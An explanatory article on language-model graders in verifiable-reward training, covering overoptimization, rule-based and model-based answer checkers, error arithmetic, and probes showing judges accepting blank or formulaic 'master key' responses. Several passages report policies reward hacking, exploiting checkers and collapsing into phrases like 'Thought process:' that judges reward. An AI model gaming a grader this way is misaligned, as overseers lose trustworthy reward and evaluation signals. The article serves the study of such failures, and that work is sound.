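# Language-model graders inside verifiable-reward training

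## How a verifiable reward is computed, and where a model enters it

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on problems whose answers a computer can check. The model writes a solution to a mathematics or programming problem, a program compares the result with a stored answer or runs it against tests, and training makes the model more likely to produce responses that pass. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in such checks, reports that most open reasoning models now depend on this method. In many pipelines, a second language model makes part of the decision. It may decide whether two answers are equivalent, re-judge answers that the rules rejected, or grade text that no rule can compare, and its verdict is used as reward in the same way as the program's.

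### Rewards learned from preferences

Reinforcement learning can train a language model, called the policy, by scoring its responses. The policy receives a prompt and generates several responses by random sampling, so the responses differ. A verifier, which can be a program, a model or a chain of both, assigns each response a number, the reward. An algorithm then changes the policy's weights to make high-reward responses more probable, and the cycle repeats, often for thousands of steps. The algorithm uses only the rewards and needs no example of a good answer, so errors in the rewards directly affect training.

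In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the older form of the method, a preference reward model computes the reward. People read two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers then modify a language model to output a single score and train it so that the preferred response in each pair tends to score higher. This model then scores responses in place of people, because training needs scores for far more responses than anyone could read.

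The stand-in is imperfect, and the policy keeps producing text unlike the text behind the original labels. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what follows. Human labels cost too much for the experiment, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters play the human judges and label 100,000 pairs of responses. They fitted smaller "proxy" models to those labels, trained policies against the proxies, and scored the policies' responses with the large "gold" model as well. The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score climbed at first and then fell, along a curve that for reinforcement learning had the form

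R(d) = d (α − β log d).

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from its starting point, and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. The curve peaks where log d = α/β − 1. Training beyond that point lowers true quality while the proxy score still improves, an effect Gao and colleagues called overoptimization. Larger proxies and more labels gave better gold scores but did not remove the peak.

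How much a policy can usefully be trained against a proxy depends on the data used to fit the proxy. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) analyses a simplified model in which each response has an independent, normally distributed true reward. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the improvement in true reward grows roughly as √min(log M, K). The log M term arises because the data give no reason to rate a response above or below average if it appears in no comparison. The policy can therefore gain no more than the best of the compared responses offers. There are at most 2M of these, and the maximum of n normally distributed scores grows only as the square root of log n. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the ceiling by a factor of about 1.4. In the paper's experiments, which used a 70-billion-parameter model as the gold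 standard and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, the law explained 97% to 99% of the variation. The gold standard is itself a model in both studies, so neither measures the loss as humans would judge it.

### A check in place of the reward model

Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, an open training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, gave RLVR its name. They kept the objective of reinforcement learning from human feedback and swapped the reward model for a verification function v. For a prompt x and a response y, training maximises the average of

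v(x, y) − β KL(policy ‖ starting model), with v = α for a correct response and 0 otherwise.

They set α to 10, though many pipelines use 1. Their training set had about 30,000 prompts. Half were school and competition mathematics problems with known answers. The other half were instructions with a constraint that a program can test, such as a fixed number of paragraphs.

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, made the approach popular. The policy had to put its final answer to a math problem in a marked box, and it received a reward of 1 if that answer matched the stored reference answer and 0 otherwise. For programming problems, the researchers ran the code against test cases. A separate reward covered the format of the response. They left out mathematical proofs because proofs are hard to check automatically.

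Guo and colleagues kept neural reward models away from reasoning tasks because, in their experience, such models are prone to reward hacking in large-scale training, meaning that the policy exploits flaws in the reward to score well without doing what the designers intended. They added that retraining the reward model to keep up would take a lot of computation and complicate the pipeline. They did use a preference reward model for general helpfulness, and they documented an example of reward hacking in one run, where the reward score rose while the policy's performance on Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems, fell. In the final training stage, they used preference rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps.

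*Tülu 3* made a more modest case, based on a comparison. Lambert and colleagues tried adding a reward model's score to the verifiable reward on school mathematics problems. They advised against it because the verifiable reward alone gave better results on the mathematics test, and the combination made average scores across other benchmarks noisier. They did not claim that verifiable rewards prevent overoptimization. When they loosened the KL penalty and let the policy drift further, its average across all benchmarks usually dropped, and they also recorded overoptimized responses to the constraint prompts. A reward for correct arithmetic does nothing to preserve the policy's other skills, and a program that counts paragraphs does not measure their quality.

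A fixed comparison of "7" with "7" has no fitted parameters and is unaffected by the surrounding prose, but a working pipeline usually has more parts. Gupta and Joshi cite an earlier survey that presents RLVR as effectively eliminating reward hacking, on the ground that a policy cannot trick a compiler or a proof checker. That argument covers the fixed comparison but not the rest of the pipeline.

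### One answer through the pipeline

A question might ask for the probability that a fair coin lands heads, with "0.5" as the reference answer. The policy samples a group of responses, 16 per question in DeepSeek's training. One response contains correct reasoning and gives 1/2 as its boxed final answer.

An extraction program first finds the box and copies its contents. Extraction rules differ between pipelines. For school mathematics, Lambert and colleagues took the last number in the response, which works for whole-number answers but could return 2 here.

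The rule-based checker then compares the extracted answer with the reference. If it compares them as strings, "1/2" and "0.5" don't match and the answer fails, an example Gupta and Joshi use to introduce the problem. A numeric rule that evaluates both sides would accept the answer, and so would a symbolic algebra library. Adding rules helps, but someone has to foresee each kind of equivalence and write a rule for it. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) mentions 0.5π and 90° in a geometry problem, and "3 hours" and "180 minutes".

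The alternative is a model fallback. In the design that Huang and colleagues tested, the rules run first, and a language model then judges only the responses that the rules marked wrong. Suppose the coin pipeline has string rules and this kind of fallback. The rules reject "1/2", but the fallback model receives the reference and the answer and outputs that they are equivalent, so the reward becomes 1. The update algorithm receives only that 1, with no record of which component produced it.

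Now suppose another response in the same group restates the question and stops without giving an answer. The extraction program finds nothing, so the rules reject the response. In a pipeline that uses only rules, the reward is 0. In a pipeline with a fallback, responses that the rules reject go to the model, including this one, unless the developer has added a guard that returns 0 whenever extraction fails. The model's prompt then contains the reference answer, "0.5", and either a blank or irrelevant text where the extracted answer should be. The correct verdict is obvious to a human reader, but nothing in the pipeline ensures that the model outputs it. If the model outputs "correct", the response earns a reward of 1, the same as a response that solved the problem.

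A fallback model can change a reward from 0 to 1 but never from 1 to 0, so it can increase the number of both correct and wrong responses that are rewarded. If the rules accept a share a of wrong responses, and the model accepts a share b of the wrong responses that the rules rejected, the pipeline accepts a + (1 − a)b of all wrong responses. When a is close to zero, nearly all of the wrongly rewarded responses were accepted by the model. If the rules reject 10% of correct responses and the model rejects 40% of those, the fallback reduces the share of correct responses that go unrewarded from 10% to 4%.

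### Three places for a learned component

The fallback is one place where a language model can enter the reward. The rules have already handled the easy correct answers, so the model is left to grade correct answers in unexpected forms, wrong answers, and malformed output.

A developer can also drop the rules and send every response to an answer checker, a language model that decides whether the final answer is equivalent to the reference. The model then has to get the easy cases right as well, and it can both accept wrong answers and reject correct ones.

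Free-form graders handle tasks with no short answer to extract, such as writing an essay or giving medical advice. The grader receives the response along with a reference text, a rubric (a list of criteria) or only the task description, and returns a score. There is usually no rule-based check that can decide even part of the score.

In each of these positions, the developer may use a general model steered with a prompt or a model fine-tuned for the job. Huang and colleagues also distinguish generative checkers, which write out some reasoning before the verdict, from discriminative ones, which output the verdict directly.

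Models can also contribute earlier, when the tests are written. For programming problems without public test cases, Guo and colleagues had one of DeepSeek's models write programs that generate tests, then used known correct and incorrect submissions to filter the tests. These tests can be wrong, but once written they are fixed code, whereas a model inside the reward reads whatever the policy produces at every step.

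### False positives and false negatives

A false positive is a wrong or empty response that receives the reward. A false negative is a correct response that does not. The rejected "1/2" would have been a false negative without the fallback, and the empty response that earned 1 is a false positive. Gupta and Joshi write the two rates as

ρ⁺ = P(reward = 1 | response wrong) and ρ⁻ = P(reward = 0 | response correct).

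If errors depend only on whether the response is correct, a correct response earns 1 − ρ⁻ on average and a wrong one earns ρ⁺. The difference, 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻, is the signal left for training. When ρ⁺ is 0.1 and ρ⁻ is 0.2, 70% of the original signal remains.

Gupta and Joshi separate random errors, which occur regardless of what the response looks like, from systematic errors, which depend on some property of the response, such as a format or a keyword. A policy can learn to cause only systematic errors, by producing the property that draws an undeserved reward, and the false positive rate then changes as training goes on. That rate also depends on what counts as correct. Most pipelines require only that the final answer is right, so a lucky guess after bad reasoning counts as correct. A designer who cares about the reasoning would count it as a false positive.

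Researchers can look for problems with a verifier by having a more trusted judge score the same responses. The verifier's score is the training reward and the trusted judge's is the oracle reward, corresponding to the proxy and gold scores in the older experiments. Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o, OpenAI's general model, as the oracle. If each response gets a reward of 0 or 1, the average reward is the share of responses accepted. When a share p of responses is truly correct and the oracle makes no mistakes, the average training reward exceeds the average oracle reward by (1 − p)ρ⁺ − pρ⁻. False positives raise the training reward and false negatives lower it, so they can cancel and leave a small gap even when the verifier is inaccurate.

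### Why a checker with the answer key is still a learned reward

A model-based checker differs from a program even when both compare a response with a stored reference answer. The program applies a rule that its author wrote down and anyone can inspect. The model takes the question, the reference and the response as input text and computes a verdict using weights learned from data. The verdict will usually depend on the reference, but nothing in the design guarantees this for every response a policy might produce.

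A fine-tuned checker closely resembles a preference reward model. The developer collects responses labelled "correct" or "incorrect" instead of "better" or "worse", and trains a model to reproduce the labels. The checker is then used to grade responses from a policy that training has moved away from the labelled examples. A general model steered by a prompt doesn't need this labelling, but its weights are also fitted to data, and its output on a blank answer is a by-product of training for other purposes. Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek likewise used the term "generative reward model" for a language model that they showed the reference answer and asked for a verdict of correct or incorrect. They used it only to help select examples for supervised fine-tuning, where the policy is not repeatedly trained against the verdict. They also warned that a reward from a model, rather than from predefined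 rules, becomes easier to exploit as training progresses.

A checker that compares answers with a reference has a much narrower job than a preference model. Whether 1/2 equals 0.5 is an easier question than which of two essays people would prefer, and the answer does not depend on taste, so the checker should make fewer mistakes. The limit that Aouad and colleagues derived also does not carry over directly, because it depends on the number of preference comparisons, and a prompted checker may have none. But even with a low average error rate, overoptimization returns if the policy can produce one kind of response that the checker accepts whatever the reference is, and training finds it.

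## Rule-based checking, model fallbacks and trained answer checkers

Developers add a language model to a verifiable reward mainly because rules reject some correct answers. A good rule-based checker almost never accepts a wrong answer, so on mathematics problems a model can help only by accepting correct answers that the rules reject.

### How often rules reject correct answers

Huang and colleagues measured the misses on a fixed set of responses. They drew 1,000 questions from each of four mathematics datasets that developers use for training, and collected two responses per question from open models. GPT-4o labelled each of the 8,000 responses by comparing its final answer with the reference answer. To check the labels, two people judged 1,000 examples, and their verdicts agreed closely with GPT-4o's (Cohen's kappa was 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected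 by chance).

Precision is the share of accepted responses that are correct, and recall is the share of correct responses that the checker accepts, or 1 − ρ⁻ in the earlier notation. Three popular rule-based checkers all had a precision of at least 99% on responses from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open reasoning model. Huang and colleagues put average recall at 86%, but their detailed results match that figure for only one checker, the one in the training library Verl, which mostly compares strings. The checkers from Hugging Face and the Qwen team can also interpret LaTeX, the notation in which models usually write formulas, and their average recall was 93% and 92%, respectively.

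A person could easily spot some of the misses. The rules rejected 45° when the reference answer was π/4, and n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24 when the reference answer was the binomial coefficient C(n, 4).

Recall was lower on harder material. The Verl, Qwen and Hugging Face checkers accepted 78%, 86% and 88% of correct responses on Skywork-OR1, a challenging mathematics dataset, and 35%, 58% and 47% on WebInstruct-Verified, which covers physics, finance and other fields. Recall also fell as the model writing the responses got stronger, which Huang and colleagues attribute to complex questions that only strong models solve. False negatives therefore tend to occur on problems that a good policy could still learn from.

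Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, instead collected 226,000 responses that contained a boxed answer and that Prime Verifier, another rule-based checker, had marked wrong. Two language models then judged these responses, and both accepted the same 87,000, or 38.5%. Xu and colleagues checked 200 of those by hand and found one mistake. Because they counted a response only when both models accepted it, the true number of correct answers that Prime Verifier rejected is probably somewhat higher.

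The 38.5% is a share of rejections, not a false negative rate, although the paper's abstract presents it as a share of all responses. The share of rejections that are mistakes rises with the policy's accuracy, even when the checker doesn't change. Suppose the rules accept no wrong responses and 86% of correct ones, which is a false negative rate of 14%. If half of all responses are correct, 12% of rejections are mistakes, but if 90% of responses are correct, 56% of rejections are mistakes.

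Natural language in the reference or the response was the most common cause of these false negatives, followed by formatting and by differences in notation, such as an interval where the reference has an inequality. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) isolated the effect of formatting by rewriting 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot change their mathematical meaning, such as adding a full stop or converting a fraction to a decimal. Any rejection of these rewrites is a false negative, so the test needs no judge. The audit covered four configurations of rule-based checkers and produced 307,420 verdicts, including verdicts on wrong answers.

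| Configuration | Equivalent rewrites accepted | Main cause of failures |
|---|---|---|
| String rules from the DeepSeek-Math line | 95.2% | Whitespace and punctuation (50% of failures) |
| Exact match, then numeric, then symbolic comparison | 87.3% | Crashes, with no verdict at all |
| Math-Verify, set to read LaTeX | 79.9% | Whitespace and punctuation (93%) |
| Math-Verify, set to read plain expressions | 53.8% | Whitespace and punctuation (74%) |

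The two configurations of Math-Verify, the Hugging Face checker from the earlier comparison, gave different results on 49.9% of the pairs. Readers therefore can't tell much about how a pipeline grades from the library's name unless the developer also reports the settings.

These percentages are not estimates of recall in training, because real responses do not contain the rewrites at the rates Xin tested. They do weaken one argument for adding a language model, because a program can easily remove a trailing full stop, which would eliminate many of the failures in the audit. Answers in words, unusual notation and units that depend on the question are harder to cover with rules.

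The audit also found a rule that was too loose. The numeric stage in the second configuration treats two numbers as equal if they differ by no more than one part in 10,000. It rejected every off-by-one answer when the reference was below 10,000 and accepted every one when the reference was 10,000 or higher. With a reference of 10,000, an answer of 10,001 would receive the full reward in a pipeline that contains no language model.

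### How false negatives slow training

The cost of a false negative depends on the other responses to the same question. Many pipelines, including DeepSeek's, use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that compares each response with its group:

A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Here r is the reward for one response, and A, its advantage, determines how strongly the update raises or lowers that response's probability. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. If all rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing to the update. Suppose the policy answers a question correctly in two of eight responses, but the rules reject both because the reference answer has an unusual form. All eight rewards are then 0, and the policy learns nothing from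 the question.

Xu and colleagues measured the effect of these false negatives while training Qwen2.5-7B, an open base model with 7 billion parameters. Early in training, the rules marked about half of the questions as having no correct response. The share was only 35% when language models labelled the responses, so false negatives had removed the training signal from about 15% of the questions. These were hard questions with few correct responses, where each success is most informative.

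False negatives also tend to occur together on the same question. Gupta and Joshi cite an intraclass correlation of 0.53 between verifier failures across eight responses to one question, although shared difficulty may explain part of it. This correlation makes the rules more likely to reject every correct response in a group.

A policy can avoid some false negatives by learning the format that the rules accept. If the checker accepts "0.5" and rejects "1/2", training will favour decimals, with little harm to the policy's mathematical ability. Learning the format does not help when the reference answer is an irregular phrase or contains an error. In the training runs of Xu and colleagues, false negatives still made up about 20% of responses on average, so this adaptation had not eliminated the problem.

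### The arithmetic of a fallback

A model fallback targets these rejections. Let FP_rule and FN_rule be the rules' false positive and false negative rates, and let FP_model and FN_model be the model's. The earlier reasoning gives a combined false positive rate of FP_rule + (1 − FP_rule) × FP_model and a combined false negative rate of FN_rule × FN_model.

The formulas hold only if the model's rates are measured on responses that the rules have already rejected. A model may accept 95% of all correct answers and still accept far fewer of the awkward ones that the rules reject.

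Suppose 500 of 1,000 responses are correct, and the rules accept 86% of the correct ones and none of the wrong ones. The rules then reward 430 responses and pass 570 to the model: 70 correct and 500 wrong. If the model accepts 60% of the correct ones and 5% of the wrong ones, it rewards 42 correct responses and 25 wrong ones. Although the model rejects 95% of wrong answers, 37% of its 67 rewards are false because it receives about seven wrong responses for every correct one.

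The whole pipeline looks much better than the fallback alone. It rewards 497 responses, 472 of them correct, with 95% precision and 94.4% recall. The signal left for training under random errors, 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻, rises from 0.86 to 0.894.

The fallback does not always raise that number. With rules that accept no wrong answers, it increases the signal only if

FP_model < FN_rule × (1 − FN_model).

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.14 × 0.6, or 8.4%, so a false positive rate of 5% is low enough. If better rules accepted 93% of correct responses, the limit would fall to 4.2%, and the same model would slightly reduce the signal. Better rules leave fewer correct responses for the model to recover but do not reduce the number of wrong answers it has to judge.

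When questions are hard, a larger share of the responses that the fallback rewards are wrong. If only 100 of the 1,000 responses are correct, the rules reject 14 of those and all 900 wrong responses. The model then accepts about 8 of the 14 correct responses and 45 of the 900 wrong ones.

The 5% is also an average over all wrong responses. Most wrong responses contain a plausible answer, and a checker may reject most of these while accepting some rarer kind nearly every time. Empty responses, which always reach a fallback that has no guard, could be one example.

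### How developers build an answer checker

The simplest answer checker is a general model with a prompt. Huang and colleagues gave their untrained checkers only the reference and the extracted answer, and asked for a boxed 1 if the two were mathematically equivalent and a boxed 0 otherwise. They also told the model to return 0 for nonsense such as a random string. For fine-tuned checkers, they used a longer prompt that included the original question and instructions to compare the answers step by step. The question can be necessary, since "45" equals π/4 only if the problem asks for an angle in degrees. They left the question out for the untrained models to discourage overthinking.

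Large general models are accurate but expensive at this scale. *xVerify* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o cost $13.09 to grade about 6,100 test responses, or roughly a fifth of a cent each. Each training step in Huang and colleagues' experiments produced 8,192 responses, which would cost about $17 to grade at the same price, or thousands of dollars over several hundred steps. Most developers of answer checkers therefore use a large model to label examples and fine-tune a small model to reproduce the labels.

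xVerify is a family of such checkers with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues collected responses from 19 language models on 24 benchmarks, covering multiple choice, mathematics, short answers and classification. GPT-4o labelled every response twice, with two different prompts. People then reviewed the harder mathematics problems and any disagreements in the training set, and every example in the sets reserved for evaluation. To make the checkers tolerant of formatting, Chen and colleagues generated three to five equivalent expressions for each mathematical reference and reworded the sentences that state the final answer. The finished training set had 43,204 examples.

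In *General-Reasoner*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025) built General-Verifier to check answers to questions outside mathematics. They started with a mathematics model of 1.5 billion parameters and trained it on candidate answers and verdicts from Google's Gemini 2.0. In one example, the reference is "4.9 J" and the answer is "4.9 N·m". The rules reject this answer, but General-Verifier correctly accepts it, since a newton-metre of work is a joule. In another example, the answer gives two pressures in a full sentence, with one more decimal place than the reference.

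*Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2025) draws its checker's training examples from reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general model with 72 billion parameters, judged a policy's responses while the policy trained on 40,000 questions. Su and colleagues used the resulting 160,000 judgements to fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter checker. These examples include the formatting noise of a policy that is still changing, which a fixed collection of polished responses would lack. The policy in a later run can still come to produce responses unlike these examples.

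Xu and colleagues designed their own checker, also called TinyV, as a fallback. They trained it on 159,000 examples, half of them correct, from a pool of rejected responses and artificial variants of correct answers. They had discarded responses without a boxed answer before labelling, so the wrong answers in that material usually look like answers. Some responses that fail a rule-based check during verifiable-reward training do not.

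| Developers | Checker and size | What it reads from the policy | Source of labels | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | xVerify, 0.5–32 billion | Whole response | GPT-4o and people | Verdict |
| Ma and colleagues | General-Verifier, 1.5 billion | Extracted answer | Gemini 2.0 | Reasoning, then verdict |
| Su and colleagues | Unnamed 7-billion model | Last non-empty line | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 0 or 1, or a probability |
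| Xu and colleagues | TinyV, 1.5 billion | Extracted answer | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Grok-3-mini | Verdict |

All four also receive the question and the reference answer. Reading the whole response lets xVerify find an answer that an extraction program would miss, but it also puts far more of the policy's text into the checker's input. Ma and colleagues instead gave a reward of −0.5 whenever extraction failed, so such a response could not earn a reward from General-Verifier. For accepted answers, they subtracted up to 0.5, with a larger penalty the more the answer's length differed from the reference's. These rules restrict what the checker can reward but don't make it more accurate.

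The output format also varies. General-Verifier is generative in the sense used earlier, while Huang and colleagues classify xVerify as discriminative. Su and colleagues use "generative" differently, applying it to their checker because it predicts its verdict as a text token, even though it writes no reasoning first.

Because the model predicts a token, Su and colleagues can use the probability it assigns to "1" as a reward between 0 and 1. A doubtful match then earns, say, 0.6 instead of a full point. This is useful for long reference answers, which a response may match only in part. In their data, only 60.3% of the mathematics questions and 45.4% of the questions from other subjects had the single numerical answers that rules handle well.

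Xu and colleagues also trained a version of TinyV that analyses the answer before giving a verdict, but found it too slow for reinforcement learning. Writing out reasoning did not reliably improve GPT-4o's verdicts. In tests by Chen and colleagues, it raised accuracy from 96.4% to 97.0% on one set and lowered accuracy from 96.2% to 95.9% on another, while increasing the cost by half. Reasoning can still help when the comparison requires a calculation, such as converting degrees to radians.

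### Accuracy on fixed responses

Chen and colleagues tested xVerify on responses to familiar benchmarks and on a second set that included seven benchmarks and four models absent from its training data. The smallest version, a fine-tuned model with half a billion parameters, scored 96.9% on the first set and 95.5% on the second. GPT-4o, a much larger general model, scored 96.4% and 96.2% without written reasoning.

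When most responses are wrong, a checker can achieve high overall accuracy by rejecting nearly everything, which hides its weaknesses. On mathematics problems in the second set, a rule-based checker from DeepSeek had an accuracy of 79.8% but an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of only 11.7%. The smallest xVerify model had an accuracy of 91.9% and an F1 score of 80.0% on the same problems. Only the two largest versions in the comparison exceeded 90% on both measures.

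Models without suitable fine-tuning can do much worse when they judge every response. Gupta and Joshi report a study on MATH-500, a standard set of competition problems, in which a language model accepted 33.6% of wrong responses and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. The rules in that study accepted no wrong responses and rejected 10.4% of correct ones. If the errors were random, the remaining signal (one minus the two error rates) would be 0.50 for the model and 0.90 for the rules. In another study, AceMath-7B-RM, a mathematics reward model, erred towards rejection, accepting only 2.0% of artificially corrupted answers but rejecting 39.2% of correct ones.

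A fallback needs to be accurate on the responses that the rules reject, and Huang and colleagues tested models on those responses. The values below are averages over the four mathematics datasets.

| Checker | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, prompted | 68% | 49% |
| The same model after fine-tuning by Huang and colleagues | 73% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, prompted | 79% | 59% |
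| xVerify, 0.5 billion parameters | 79% | 62% |
| xVerify, 3 billion parameters | 90% | 78% |
| General-Verifier | 90% | 86% |

These numbers are far below the 95% or more on complete test sets, because the rules have already removed the easy correct answers. A baseline that guessed at random had a precision of 17%, so about one in six of the rejected responses was correct. From this, the false positive rate needed for the fallback formula can be roughly estimated at 5% for the prompted 1.5-billion-parameter model and 2% for General-Verifier. The first rate is close to the one in the worked example, and the second would be within the limit even with the better rule-based checkers.

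The same study shows why developers run the rules first. By itself, the prompted 1.5-billion model accepted only 72% to 78% of correct responses, depending on the dataset, while Hugging Face's rules alone accepted 88% to 95%. Small models sometimes reject an obvious match after reasoning about it. Running the rules first and then the model raised acceptance to between 90% and 98%, but precision on the hardest dataset, Skywork-OR1, dropped from 98.8% to 95.4%.

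Rule-based checkers are a less useful standard for complex answers. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) studied problems whose answers are equations, sets, matrices or piecewise functions. They collected 168 cases in which the rule-based checker Math-Verify and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 gave different verdicts, and compared both with human labels. In 94% of these cases, o3 was right and Math-Verify was wrong. Because the sample contains only disagreements, this figure doesn't measure o3's overall accuracy or the errors that both checkers share.

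### Gains measured in training

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B twice on the same mathematics questions, once with Hugging Face's rules alone and once with the prompted 1.5-billion-parameter model as a fallback. The best checkpoint averaged 55.0% on six mathematics benchmarks with rules alone and 57.3% with the fallback. The fallback run took 25.7% more training time, but training longer with rules alone did not close the gap. With the fallback, the score on AIME24, a small set of competition problems, was 5.1 points higher, while the scores on two other benchmarks were higher by half a point or less.

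That gain is larger than the static error rates would suggest. The fallback recovers about half of the 7% of correct responses that the rules miss but accepts about 5% of wrong ones, so the formula for random errors predicts almost no benefit. The comparison is loose because the error rates come from a stronger model's responses. The formula also treats all false negatives alike, which probably explains some of the difference. When no other response in a group earns a reward, recovering a correct answer makes an otherwise useless question useful for training.

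A fallback helped more where the rules were weaker. On WebInstruct-Verified, where Hugging Face's rules accept only 47% of correct responses, the model trained with General-Verifier as the fallback scored 45.0% on GPQA-Diamond, a graduate-level science test. The model trained with rules alone scored 41.4%.

Xu and colleagues found similar average gains with TinyV, of 2.6 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 2.8 for its mathematics version, with 6% added training overhead. They trained on 5,000 questions chosen because the rules had rejected correct answers to them, so the setting favours a fallback. One of their four benchmarks, HardVerify-Math, also favours a fallback because its 250 questions have answers that rules struggle to check. Qwen2.5-7B gained 10 points on that benchmark but an average of only 0.2 on the other three, where the mathematics version gained an average of 1.6.

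The grading method makes those numbers harder to interpret. Xu and colleagues used a language model to score HardVerify-Math and Prime Verifier to score the rest. Prime Verifier's rules may have rejected some correct answers from a policy that had learned to use freer formats while training with TinyV, which would hide part of the gain. On HardVerify-Math, the policy may have gained partly by learning to write answers that language models accept. Ruling out either possibility would require human grading.

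Su and colleagues' evaluation also has a problem, because Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct both supplied rewards and judged the results. On school mathematics, the policy scored 62.7% when trained with rewards from this model and 58.8% with rewards from a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter checker, which had itself been trained on the larger model's verdicts. GPT-4o agreed closely with the judge (kappa above 0.86), which limits the problem for ordinary responses but does not rule out a shared weakness that a policy could learn to exploit.

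Su and colleagues also tried a less compute-intensive way to soften a rule, which was to reward word overlap between the response and the reference. The model's mathematics score fell from 43.4% before training to 41.7% after. Training with a strict rule that rewarded only answers containing the reference gave 57.2%. Partial credit therefore helps only if the score tracks correctness, which word overlap fails to do.

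A checker can also let developers train on questions they would otherwise discard. Xu and colleagues found that training on 5,000 questions with easily checked answers led to a score of 53.0% on HardVerify-Math. Training on questions with hard-to-check answers led to 58.6% even with the imperfect rules, and to 68.7% with TinyV. Aggarwal and colleagues applied this idea to 248,000 graduate-level problems whose answers are complex mathematical objects. Training on them raised the average of four models on a matching benchmark by 7 to 18 points over the untrained versions, and GPT-OSS-120B, an open model with 120 billion parameters, gave the best results as the checker. These gains combine the effects of the new questions, reinforcement learning and the checker, so they do not isolate the checker's contribution. The same limitation applies to General-Reasoner, which introduced its new dataset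 and General-Verifier together.

Training on such questions may not require a model-based checker. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) presents VeriFree, a method that trains the policy to assign a higher probability to the reference answer, without judging whether a response is correct. VeriFree matched or exceeded training with a model-based checker on general reasoning and mathematics benchmarks, without keeping a second model in memory. The gains over rules therefore show that false negatives matter, but not that a learned checker is the best remedy.

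A more accurate checker does not always produce a better policy. Fine-tuning raised the recall of Huang and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter checker from 49% to 62% and its precision from 68% to 73%. But the best policy trained with the fine-tuned checker scored 55.6%, against 57.3% with the original. Later in the run with the fine-tuned checker, the policy also learned to exploit it.

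## Empty and formulaic responses that answer checkers accept

The accuracy tests described so far used responses in which a model had tried to solve the problem. A policy in training can also produce a lone full stop, or a heading with nothing under it, and a checker may treat those very differently. Researchers study such cases with static probes, which involve no training. They pick a response that cannot be correct, run a checker on it with many questions and reference answers, and count how often the checker accepts it. Every acceptance is a false positive, so the results need no labelling. A rule-based checker should have no false positives on these probes, because a response such as a single colon matches no reference answer.

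### Ten responses and twelve judges

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran such a probe in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* after one of their training runs collapsed into phrases like "Thought process:", which the judge kept rewarding. They called their ten trigger responses "master keys". Four are nearly empty: a space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. The other six introduce a solution without giving one: "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step.", and the word "Solution" in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish.

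They submitted each of the ten as the entire response to 18,252 questions from five test sets. GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (competition problems) and AIME (harder competition problems) cover mathematics. The Multi-subject set from Su and colleagues and a sample of NaturalReasoning cover other fields, often with longer reference answers.

Seven of the twelve judges were general models that shared one prompt, which contained the question, the response and the reference answer. They were instructed to output only YES or NO, and to choose NO if the solution was unclear, incomplete or ambiguous, so accepting a blank response violated the instructions. Three more were fine-tuned checkers with their own prompts. The last two were checkers that Zhao and colleagues had hardened against empty and formulaic responses, and both averaged below 1%.

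The table gives the other ten. "Average" is the mean false positive rate over all ten responses and five datasets, and "highest" is the rate for the worst combination of response and dataset. Kappa measures agreement with people on 500 ordinary responses.

| Judge | Average | Highest | Worst combination | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | Blank, AIME | 0.81 |
| Llama-3-8B | 76.9% | 92.0% | Blank, AIME | 0.73 |
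| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | "Thought process:", GSM8K; "Solution", AIME | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | "Let's solve this problem step by step.", GSM8K | 0.90 |
| Omni-Judge, a fine-tuned mathematics checker | 14.3% | 54.1% | "Thought process:", Multi-subject | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | "Solution", MATH | 0.80 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | Blank, MATH | – |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% | "Thought process:", AIME | 0.70 |
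| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | "Let's solve this problem step by step.", GSM8K | – |
| Su and colleagues' 7-billion checker | 1.1% | 11.5% | Blank, NaturalReasoning | 0.91 |

A checker's accuracy on ordinary responses is a poor guide to how often it accepts trigger responses. Qwen2.5-72B agreed with people almost as closely as GPT-4o did, but accepted more than four times as many trigger responses. Qwen2.5-72B also labelled the training examples for Su and colleagues' checker, which accepted almost no trigger responses. A fine-tuned checker does not necessarily share the weakness of the model that labelled its examples.

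General-Verifier's average acceptance rate of 9.7% makes it look safer than it is, because a policy needs only one response that works. Averaged over the datasets, the checker accepted a blank and "Thought process:" about 45% of the time each, and the other eight responses about 1% of the time. Ma and colleagues' penalty for failed extraction would stop a blank from being rewarded, but it does not help if the policy writes "Thought process:" inside the answer box.

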